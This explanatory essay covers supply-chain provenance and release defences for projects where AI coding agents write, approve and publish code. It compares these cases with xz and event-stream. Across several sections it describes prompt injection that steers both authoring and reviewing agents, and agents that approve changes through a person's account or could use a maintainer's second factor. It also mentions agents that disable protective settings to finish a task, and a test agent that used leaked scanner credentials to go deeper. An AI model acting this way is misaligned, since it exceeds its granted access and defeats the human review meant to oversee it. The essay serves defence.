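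The author's name on an unsigned commit is only text and doesn't prove who wrote the code. *Copilot commit signing* (2025) is a developer's account of making a commit in June 2025 that appeared to come from GitHub's agent. Only the missing verification badge showed that it was forged. Copilot couldn't sign its commits then, so the developer had to turn off a rule requiring signatures before accepting the agent's real work. Copilot has signed every commit since April 2026, so anyone who looks for the badge can now easily spot such a forgery.

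A Verified badge can still mislead, because GitHub itself signs some commits that programs make through its service. The worm that spread from keyv exploited this. Aguirre found that its commits carried the author name "claude" and appeared as Verified. The same false name had been used at TanStack, but this time it came with GitHub's signature. Aguirre suspects that the attacker chose the name because developers are used to skimming past agents' commits, and advises reading the badge as proof that GitHub's interface made the commit, "not proof that a human meant to".

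An agent's identity can also be genuine while somebody else directs it. On 29 April 2026, attackers published malicious versions of four packages from the software company SAP. Mend's *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP* (2026) reports that the attackers used an AI coding assistant's GitHub permissions to get harmful code into a company's repository, a method Mend had not seen in any earlier supply chain attack. Checking that the assistant's account was real would not have helped.

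"Co-authored-by" labels are weaker evidence than signatures because they are lines in the commit message, where the author can add any name or leave one out. Commits from Copilot's hosted agent are a partial exception. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that these commits list Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. GitHub's service now signs them, and a Git signature covers the message as well as the code, so nobody can change the label without breaking the signature. When a commit comes from a developer's laptop, the same label is only a claim by that developer.

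Some projects use labels to settle who is responsible for code rather than to prove anything about it. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* quotes the Linux kernel's rule that an "Assisted-by" line should name the agent and model, and that agents must not add "Signed-off-by" lines. A contributor adds "Signed-off-by" to certify the right to submit the code, and the kernel's developers hold that only a human can legally do so. Fedora treats the human contributor as the author, fully accountable for the change. These rules work well only if contributors are honest, because Git accepts a "Signed-off-by" line whether a person or an agent adds it.

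### Recording the model, the instructions and the tools

None of these labels shows what the agent was asked to do or what it read along the way. GitHub has offered that for its own hosted agent since March 2026, when it began adding a permanent link from each Copilot commit to the logs of the session that produced it. Developers have proposed broader records, at quite different stages of completion:

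- agentdiff is an open-source tool that people can already install. It works with several vendors' agents and saves a signed record in the repository of the agent, the model, part of the prompt and the exact lines that the agent wrote.
- Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format from the company behind the Cursor code editor. It can record the model, a link to the conversation and the lines produced, and it marks them as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The draft specifies no signature. In April the consultancy Thoughtworks placed it in its "Assess" category and reported early interest from teams (Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026)).
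- Birkholz and Heldt (2026), in *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, propose a common format for the whole session, including messages, tool use and the model's written reasoning. It too is a draft.
- TRACE is an open specification for records that a machine's hardware vouches for. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes records that link the software an agent ran to its environment and the policies applied to it. The security company OPAQUE developed it, with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft among others.
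- Syed and Khan (2026), in *Resource-Optimized and Energy-Aware Agentic AI Framework Anchored on Blockchain*, would have security agents sign their findings and store them on a blockchain, where a program decides whether a release may proceed. This is a research proposal.

The value of these records depends on who writes them. A valid Agent Trace record can state only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, without naming the model. A signature on such a record would show that nobody had edited it later, but not that it was true or complete when the tool wrote it.

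A record can also have a correct digest and still be incomplete. When Hossen had coding agents list the files behind an approval, the agents got the digest right in 61 of 62 records, but two records left out the crucial files and nothing distinguished them from the good ones. Hossen recommends that the checking software calculate the digest itself and treat the agent's list as a proposal to check against a source it can verify. For the same reason, logs that the platform keeps are preferable to summaries that the agent writes.

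TRACE tries to solve part of this problem by using hardware to attest to what ran. Even a perfect record of this kind would show that a certain model ran under certain rules, but not whether it ignored the hostile sentence in the issue it was reading. A full session log would preserve that sentence for an investigator who knows to look for it. The log still can't rule out that the model was steered, because its output may not reveal what influenced it.

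### A release with no human approval

Suppose Ines asks a hosted agent to fix how quaydate handles time zones. She has set the repository to require passing tests and one approval, and she lets a review agent give it. Most of this is already possible with GitHub's own products. Copilot can approve pull requests, and GitHub also offers a feature called Agent Merge, in which Copilot watches a pull request and fixes whatever is blocking it. The release then leaves these records:

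1. The first agent makes a signed commit. It names Ines as co-author and links to the session logs.
2. The second agent approves the pull request. GitHub records its account and the version it approved.
3. A bot merges the change and creates the tag 2.5.0. GitHub records the bot's account.
4. The tag starts the publishing workflow. Its build provenance ties the package to the commit, the workflow and the build service.

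Every record can be accurate, and Ines did nothing after assigning the task. A user who checks all of them can establish the following:

| Claim | Status | Evidence and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The package came from this repository | Provable | Build provenance names the repository and workflow. Ruling out interference from other builds takes Build Level 3. |
| It is unaltered since the build | Provable | The package's digest matches the signed one. |
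| This account submitted the change | Provable under conditions | The platform must record who logged in, because the author name in a commit can be false. This doesn't show who was using the account. |
| A person read it | Not provable | An approval shows at most that someone approved. Here, only an agent did. |
| The agent was not steered | Not provable | Logs can reveal steering but can't rule it out. |
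| The change is harmless | Not provable | Tests, scans and reviews can find harm but can't exclude it. |

If Ines had approved the change herself from an account that no agent could use, a user could prove that a person had approved it. The fourth row would still read "not provable", because she might have clicked the button without reading the change. SLSA lists this kind of rubber-stamping among the threats it doesn't currently address, along with collusion between reviewers and changes designed to look harmless.

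### The same checks on xz and event-stream

No coding agent took part in either of the older attacks, so they are a fair test of how much these tools ever guaranteed. Suppose both projects had used today's build and source provenance, and users had checked it:

| Claim | xz 5.6.0 | event-stream and flatmap-stream |
|---|---|---|
| The package came from this repository | The check would have failed, because the archive held a file that the repository lacked | True of event-stream 3.3.6, but false of the harmful flatmap-stream |
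| It is unaltered since the build | Provable | Provable |
| This account submitted the change | Provable for Jia Tan's account | Provable for right9ctrl's account |
| A person read it | Not provable | Not provable |
| Nobody steered the people involved | Not provable, and Collin had been under pressure from what were probably invented users | Not provable |
| The change is harmless | Not provable, and false | Not provable, and false |

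The main improvement is in the first row. Both attackers hid the decisive code in a published package but not in the public repository, and users who required matching provenance would have blocked that. This requirement might not have stopped either attacker, though. Jia Tan could merge changes and could have tried adding the missing file to the repository, where somebody would have been more likely to notice it.

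Source Level 4 would have been a bigger obstacle to the xz attack, because Collin or another trusted person would have had to approve each of Jia Tan's changes. It is hard to guess whether Collin would have caught the harmful ones. The attacker had disguised part of the backdoor as compressed test files, which nobody can check by reading. SLSA's strict requirement that platforms show changes in readable form covers only plain text. By then Collin had also relied on Jia Tan for more than a year. If Jia Tan had first persuaded him to admit Hans Jansen as another maintainer, one attacker might have supplied both approvals. SLSA forbids that arrangement, but the project would have had to discover that the two names belonged to one person.

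The source levels offer less protection against what happened to event-stream. Tarr had handed the project over, so right9ctrl was the legitimate maintainer. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, from an older version of the specification, describes a very similar case, in which the author of a popular browser extension sells it and the new owner adds code that mines bitcoin at users' expense. It puts this outside SLSA's scope, because trust in a producer is separate from the integrity of what they produce. A user could have refused event-stream for having only one active maintainer, but that policy would also have excluded it under Tarr, along with many harmless packages.

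For the last three rows, the evidence is no better when a person wrote or approved the code than when an agent did. Even steering isn't new, since Kumar and Ens influenced a human maintainer of xz with a few emails, and no signature on xz could have recorded that.

### Whether an agent author changes anything

There are reasons to think agents make no difference to provenance. Provenance never proved good intent, both older attacks used properly granted access, and a line of code does the same thing whoever wrote it. The view also fits one of SLSA's guiding principles, "trust code, not individuals", which is based on the fact that individuals make mistakes, lose their credentials and sometimes act maliciously.

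This argument is right for build provenance. Who wrote the commit doesn't affect whether a digest matches or whether a workflow ran in Ines's repository, so those guarantees still hold when an agent is involved before the build.

The argument fails for Source Level 4, because that level does depend on individuals. The older specification explains that it uses "two trusted persons" as a proxy for the intent of the software's producer. The proxy is reasonable because each person has something to lose by approving a bad change, and an attacker who has fooled one of them usually still has to fool the other. If agents take over both roles, neither reason holds in the same way.

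Collin was accountable for his work in the ordinary sense. After the attack, he could state which archives he had made and which Jia Tan had made, and other people had reason to believe him. Having a human behind an account does not guarantee such accountability, since nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. An agent can also answer questions about its work, but it has no reputation or job at stake, and Anthropic's retraction over the PyPI case shows that a model's account of its own beliefs is weak evidence.

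The kernel's and Fedora's rules make a human answer for the agent's work. That seems the right default, and it means someone can still lose commit rights over a bad change. It works less well when the responsible person never made the decision. At Bashi, agents submitted approvals through Manji's account, and nobody recorded which of them were Manji's own decisions. Holding Manji accountable would settle whom to blame, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had understood the code.

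One advantage of agents is that a hosted agent can leave a log of the text it read and the tools it used. No such record exists for Jia Tan. If maintainers keep these logs where the agent can't alter them, and somebody reads them, they may explain a bad change better than a human author's memory would. The logs help mostly after the harm is done, and they don't make up for a missing reviewer.

The loss of independence is probably more serious. The product that writes the code often reviews it too, and even agents from different vendors may read the same issue and instruction files. If one planted text can manipulate both the authoring agent and the reviewing agent, whoever planted it influences two accounts, which projects following SLSA are supposed to prevent. *GitInject* demonstrated the attack on reviewing agents, but nobody appears to have measured how often a single text manipulates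 both the author and the reviewer. Jia Tan took fourteen months to gain a trusted role in one project, and under a real two-party rule would still have needed Collin's approval for every change.

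## Limiting the damage of a bad release

Suppose a harmful commit has passed every review in quaydate's repository, perhaps because one planted text steered both the agent that wrote it and the agent that approved it. Later defences can still keep it from reaching the hotel booking site, even if nobody in the project has understood the code. They restrict which jobs can publish, hold a new version until a person confirms it, look for releases that nobody intended, or make users wait before installing.

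### Separating the agent from the release job

An agent's CI job should have no way to affect a release. Cline's issue-sorting agent had no publishing key and couldn't create a tag, but it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which was apparently enough to affect a release. At TanStack, a shared cache connected an outsider's pull request to the release job. Both attacks would have failed if the release job had downloaded its libraries afresh instead of using the cache. Doing so slows releases, which hardly matters for quaydate but matters more for a project that publishes every night.

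Since June 2026, GitHub has not let workflow runs that outsiders can start write to the main branch's cache. GitHub says that a small set of workflows will therefore need a second workflow, started by a trusted event, to save to that cache for them. The change doesn't cover ordinary pushes, so a project whose agent has push access should still keep the cache out of its release job.

Building and uploading in separate jobs, as PyPI recommends, would also have helped TanStack. Its tests failed on the day of the attack, so an upload job that required them to pass would never have started, and only that job could have requested an identity token. If the attacker had kept the tests passing, the upload job could still have published an altered package from the build job, so splitting the jobs protects the credential better than the package.

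Preventing the attack on @7nohe would have required a different restriction, because any GitHub user could start that project's release workflow. Since June, GitHub has let administrators limit who can start workflows and which types of event can trigger them. A rule allowing only maintainers to start workflows would have stopped the attack, but each project or organisation has to set one up.

GitHub's safer code-fetching tool, by contrast, reached many projects automatically when GitHub extended the protection to older versions on 16 July. GitHub notes that projects pinned to one exact version have to upgrade manually. Pinning is normally good practice because it prevents anyone from changing a component unnoticed. Some of the more careful projects will therefore have received this protection last.

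### Confirmation at the registry

None of this stops an agent that is allowed to create quaydate's release tags, because the agent can use the release job as intended. A hold at the registry can stop such an agent, because the hold comes after everything in CI.

npm made such a hold, called staged publishing, generally available in May 2026. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), the workflow uploads the finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a two-factor login. A project can also restrict its trusted publisher to staging, in which case npm rejects any attempt by that workflow to publish directly.

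With that restriction in place, TanStack's 84 harmful versions would have waited in the queue, because the stolen identity token could only have staged them. The same is true of the @7nohe packages and those published under Red Hat's name. At Cline, staging would have helped only if the company had also disabled its old key, which could publish directly. Staging would not have protected event-stream, because right9ctrl was the person entitled to approve releases.

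Staged publishing protects against a misbehaving agent only if the agent can't use the maintainer's second factor. If Ines is logged in to npm on the laptop where her agent runs, and that laptop can also supply the second-factor code, the agent might approve the release as her, much as Bashi's agents approved pull requests through Manji's account. GitHub recommends approving from a trusted device, which for Ines should probably mean a phone or security key that the agent can't reach.

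Staged publishing requires Ines to be available for every release, which automation was supposed to make unnecessary. She might also approve a package without inspecting it, though she can refuse a release she wasn't expecting without reading its code. Staged publishing is optional, and InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) observes that only the moderate changes arrive automatically.

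The equivalents elsewhere are looser. An upload to PyPI or RubyGems becomes installable within seconds, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). On PyPI, the closest option for Ines is to require a reviewer on GitHub before the upload, but that doesn't stop somebody with a stolen key from uploading. Linux distributions do put a person between the developer and users. Fedora, for example, reviews packages. Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, also requires a maintainer to merge each update. At gem.coop, a community-run server for Ruby packages, users can choose a source that holds new versions back for 48 hours, though nobody has to approve them.

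npm also began freezing some accounts in June. When the owner of a high-impact account changes its email address or logs in with a recovery code, npm makes the account read-only for 72 hours, so that the real owner has time to object. InfoQ quotes a commenter, lrvick, who bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. A password reset could then have let lrvick send code to roughly 70,000 companies. An owner who has abandoned an address is unlikely to notice anything in three days, or in thirty.

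### Alerts and automated scanning

SLSA estimates that an alert on packages published by failed runs could have shortened TanStack's exposure by hours. The Cline release should also have been easy to flag, because somebody used a stolen key to publish it outside the project's release workflow. Expert Insights reports that Intel 471 recommends watching for unusual publishing, unusual requests for identity tokens, and releases with no matching source code.

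Alerts are easy to set up, but they arrive after publication, and someone has to be awake to act on them. Cline's bad version was published at 3:26 in the morning. TanStack's maintainers couldn't withdraw most of the affected versions even after they learned of the problem. An alert is more useful while the registry is still holding the release back from users.

Registries' own scanners run around the clock. PyPI's scanner removed the Anthropic test package after about an hour. GitHub scans more than 30,000 npm packages a day for malware and has people confirm the detections, according to a summary of its post *Securing the open source supply chain across GitHub*. The human check protects harmless packages from false alarms but takes staff and time.

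Scanners are best at finding code that behaves like malware. The malicious code in event-stream did nothing on most machines, so a scanner that only ran it might have found nothing wrong. If an agent weakened a security check in quaydate, the change would look like an ordinary bug, and a malware scanner would probably pass it.

### Rebuilding the package elsewhere

A rebuilder is an independent party that builds a package from the same source on its own machines and publishes the result. SLSA notes that a poisoned cache at the original project doesn't affect the rebuilder, so users who install the rebuilt version avoid the attack. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces an identical package, anyone can also compare the two versions to detect a difference.

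TanStack's harmful packages would have failed that comparison, because the malware came from the cache, not the repository. Cline's bad release would have failed it too, and Bitwarden's probably would have, if the attacker repackaged an older release as SafeDep's evidence suggests. But rebuilding wouldn't have exposed the attack on keyv, where the malware was in the repository, and it wouldn't expose anything Ines's agent commits to quaydate.

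Rebuilding xz would have helped only if the build started from the repository, which lacked the backdoor's trigger. Linux distributions were already compiling xz themselves, but often from Jia Tan's archive, so they reproduced the backdoor.

Rebuilding probably takes the most work of the defences here. Somebody has to run a second build system, and many projects would first have to remove timestamps and other details that make each build slightly different. A rebuilder also lags behind the original, so its users have to wait for new versions.

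### How long the bad versions were available

Users can impose a wait themselves with a release cooldown, a rule against installing a version until it has been public for a set time. With a seven-day cooldown, the booking site's CI job would keep using quaydate 2.4.0 for a week after 2.4.1 appeared. If somebody discovered a problem in that week, the maintainers or the registry could withdraw 2.4.1 before the site fetched it.

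How well this works depends on how long bad versions stay up:

| Case | Time available | What ended it | Would a seven-day cooldown have protected users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic test package | About 1 hour | PyPI's automatic removal | Yes |
| Bitwarden | 93 minutes by its own account, about 2 hours by npm's record | Bitwarden's security team | Yes |
| TanStack | About half an hour to the first public report, hours in total | A researcher's report, then removal by npm | Yes |
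| Cline | About 8 hours | Cline's replacement release and warning | Yes |
| xz 5.6.0 | 34 days | Freund's disclosure | No, 27 days would have remained |
| event-stream (through flatmap-stream) | 52 days | Users' reports, then removal by npm | No, 45 days would have remained |

A seven-day cooldown would therefore have kept four of the six from ordinary users. A one-day cooldown would have stopped the same four, since all of them were over within a day. In *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, mcollina also argues for waiting 24 hours, saying that most malicious versions disappear within hours.

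William Woodruff, who made an influential case for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten attacks and found that eight had windows of less than a week. LWN quotes his estimate that cooldowns would reduce exposure by 80 to 90 percent, and his warning that some attackers will evade detection. The samples of six and ten cases are both small, and they exclude attacks that nobody has noticed yet, whose windows have no known end.

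Version 3.3.6 of event-stream was already 26 days old when the harmful version of its dependency flatmap-stream appeared, so a cooldown that checked only the packages a project names directly would not have delayed the malware. Several newer tools, including the JavaScript installer pnpm and Ruby's Bundler, also apply the cooldown to indirect dependencies.

The seven-day rule is partly hypothetical for xz, because people get xz through Linux distributions, which have their own waiting periods. On Debian, a new version normally spends 2 to 10 days in the unstable branch before it moves to testing, and the backdoor reached testing despite that wait. Debian's stable branch has a separate and much slower release process, and the backdoor hadn't reached it when Freund disclosed the attack.

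### Who waits, and for how long

Cooldowns began as protection against broken builds. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Renovate, a tool that proposes dependency updates. Renovate added a waiting period in 2019 because npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, and a withdrawn package could break other people's builds. Most other tools added cooldowns in 2025 and 2026, for security.

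Few projects chose to delay updates while doing so was optional. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, and found that 135 (9 percent) had set a cooldown by the end of April 2026. The usual cooldown was seven days, and no project that adopted one had abandoned it entirely. Another repository had misnamed the setting, so its updates were not delayed.

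In July GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot's routine updates. That should have a much larger effect than years of advice, but it covers only updates that Dependabot proposes. The booking site got quaydate 2.4.1 without Dependabot, when its installer followed a flexible version rule during a rebuild. Protecting the site would take a cooldown in the installer itself. pnpm has applied a one-day cooldown by default since version 11, while npm and the main Python installers offer cooldowns as an option. Developers of Go and PHP's Composer were still discussing the feature when *Package managers need to cool down* last surveyed those tools.

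Tools also differ in the date from which they measure a version's age. For the reusable components of GitHub workflows, Dependabot counts from the commit date rather than the release date, so it can treat a version released yesterday as several months old.

Companies can instead enforce a wait outside the developer's machine. *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (Zorz, 2026) describes a service that GitHub announced in October. The service checks each npm package against a company's policy before the package reaches a laptop, a build or a coding agent, and can block both known malware and new versions. This seems better suited to agents than a setting in the project, because an agent with permission to edit that setting could turn it off to finish a task. But the firewall only works if npm is configured to use it, so a company would also need to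 prevent agents from changing that configuration.

### Late fixes and first installers

A cooldown delays urgent repairs as well as harmful releases. If quaydate 2.4.1 closed a security hole that attackers were already using, the booking site would stay exposed for an extra week. Most tools therefore provide exemptions. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, and instructs pnpm and Yarn to skip their own waits for those updates. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait when the installed version has a known vulnerability. These exemptions work only if somebody has identified the problem and published a notice. If a maintainer fixes a bug without realising that it was a security hole, users will wait the full week for the fix.

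The other objection is that somebody has to install each release first. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers, and that cooldowns stop working if everybody waits. The usual reply is that security companies install new packages on purpose, and a cooldown gives their scanners time to finish.

The cases in the table mostly support that reply. PyPI's scanner ended one of the short attacks, Bitwarden says its own security team caught another, and an outside researcher reported the one on TanStack. The two long attacks were found because people were using the software. If everyone had waited a week to install xz, Freund might have noticed the slow logins a week later. So the free-rider objection is strongest for slow attacks, which a week's wait doesn't prevent.

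But installing first is dangerous for scanners too. One of the 15 systems that ran the Anthropic test package was a security company's scanner, and the agent used credentials the scanner leaked to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic believes that this scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. A scanner should instead treat every package as unsafe and run it on an isolated machine that holds no useful credentials. This makes scanning more expensive, and a company that does it wrong suffers damage that everyone who waited to install avoids.

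*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes that the registry impose the wait instead. New versions would sit in a public queue while scanners examined them, volunteers tried them and the registry notified every maintainer. The queue would protect even developers who install a package by hand and forget the project's settings. With such a queue, Cline's maintainers would also have learned about version 2.3.0 before any user could install it.

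Having the registry delay new releases seems better than asking every project to configure its own delay, but the registry would need a faster process for urgent fixes and people to run it. The proposal suggests charging companies for quicker reviews. npm's staged publishing already provides the queue, but only for projects that choose it, and a maintainer can approve a version seconds after it arrives.

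Some developers think delays are the wrong remedy and want authors to sign their packages, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. In the discussion that InfoQ reports, a commenter called acdha replied that distributions are safer mainly because few people can push updates and the updates are delayed. A compromised build system will sign a compromised package, and so would an agent that can use Ines's signing key.

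### Routes that the new rules leave open

Another change in 2026 affects the installation scripts that authors include in their packages. npm had run these scripts automatically for sixteen years, but Rojas (2026) reports in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8* that they now need the user's approval. With the new version of npm, Cline's bad release would have needed that approval before putting OpenClaw on people's machines. Several popular packages have legitimate installation scripts, so some builds will break until somebody reviews and approves them. An agent told to fix a broken build may approve the scripts without much thought.

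Attackers were already using other ways to start their code. Expert Insights lists several from Intel 471's review:

- In May, the malicious code in node-ipc, a JavaScript library, ran only when an application loaded the package.
- In June, one wave of the Miasma campaign moved its code into the step that compiles parts of a package, which some scanners didn't inspect.
- Another group's code started when a developer opened the package's folder in the editor VS Code and marked it as trusted.
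- A worm found in February altered the settings of Claude Desktop and the code editors Cursor and Windsurf, so that the AI assistant itself collected the developer's credentials.

All of these came before npm changed its default in July, so they can't be reactions to the change taking effect, though GitHub had announced it in June. They show that blocking installation scripts stops only one of the ways malicious code can start. A cooldown has an advantage because it delays the whole package, however its code starts.

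Attackers also use routes other than packages. *5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours* (Kurmi, 2026) describes attacks on 18 and 19 May through an editor extension, a PyPI package, components of GitHub workflows and npm. The attackers breached GitHub itself through the extension, which had 2.2 million installations. VS Code now waits two hours before updating extensions automatically, but not for trusted publishers, including Microsoft and OpenAI, or for anything a user installs by hand. A two-hour wait would have been long enough to avoid the Anthropic test package and perhaps Bitwarden's bad release, but not Cline's.

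### Which versions coding agents choose

Coding agents also install packages, and they often specify a version they remember from training. That version may be years old and have known vulnerabilities, so the project can miss fixes released since then.

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, without naming a library or version. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of the 146 runs that counted (29 percent), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39 percent). Many of these cases involved GitHub workflow files, where both agents wrote an old version in every run. Without those cases, the rates fall to about 10 and 22 percent. Neither agent chose an outdated version with npm or PyPI, mostly because they used installation tools that look up the newest one.

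YUL checks each dependency against the registry before the agent's edit reaches the disk. If the version is out of date, YUL blocks the edit and gives the agent the current version number. In a second set of runs, this corrected 39 of 42 outdated choices by Opus and 52 of 54 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek sometimes flagged YUL's message as a possible prompt injection because the recommended versions were newer than anything in its training data. In two runs, it never applied the correction. In another failure, the agent kept the older version because the newest one wouldn't have worked with the rest of the project.

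YUL's rule conflicts with cooldowns because it requires the latest release, which on the morning of 17 February would have been Cline's bad one. Sharma and colleagues treat cooldowns as part of the problem because they keep projects on old versions longer. They are right to worry about known vulnerabilities, but an agent that always takes the newest version is also one of the first to install each release, usually on a machine with credentials.

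YUL also rejects nonexistent packages, which agents sometimes invent. That check would have stopped an agent from declaring the package named in Anthropic's exercise, but only until Mythos 5 published it. A cooldown would have blocked it for another week. The two rules could work together if the agent had to take the newest version that is at least a week old, or a more recent one if it fixes a known vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues did not test that combination.
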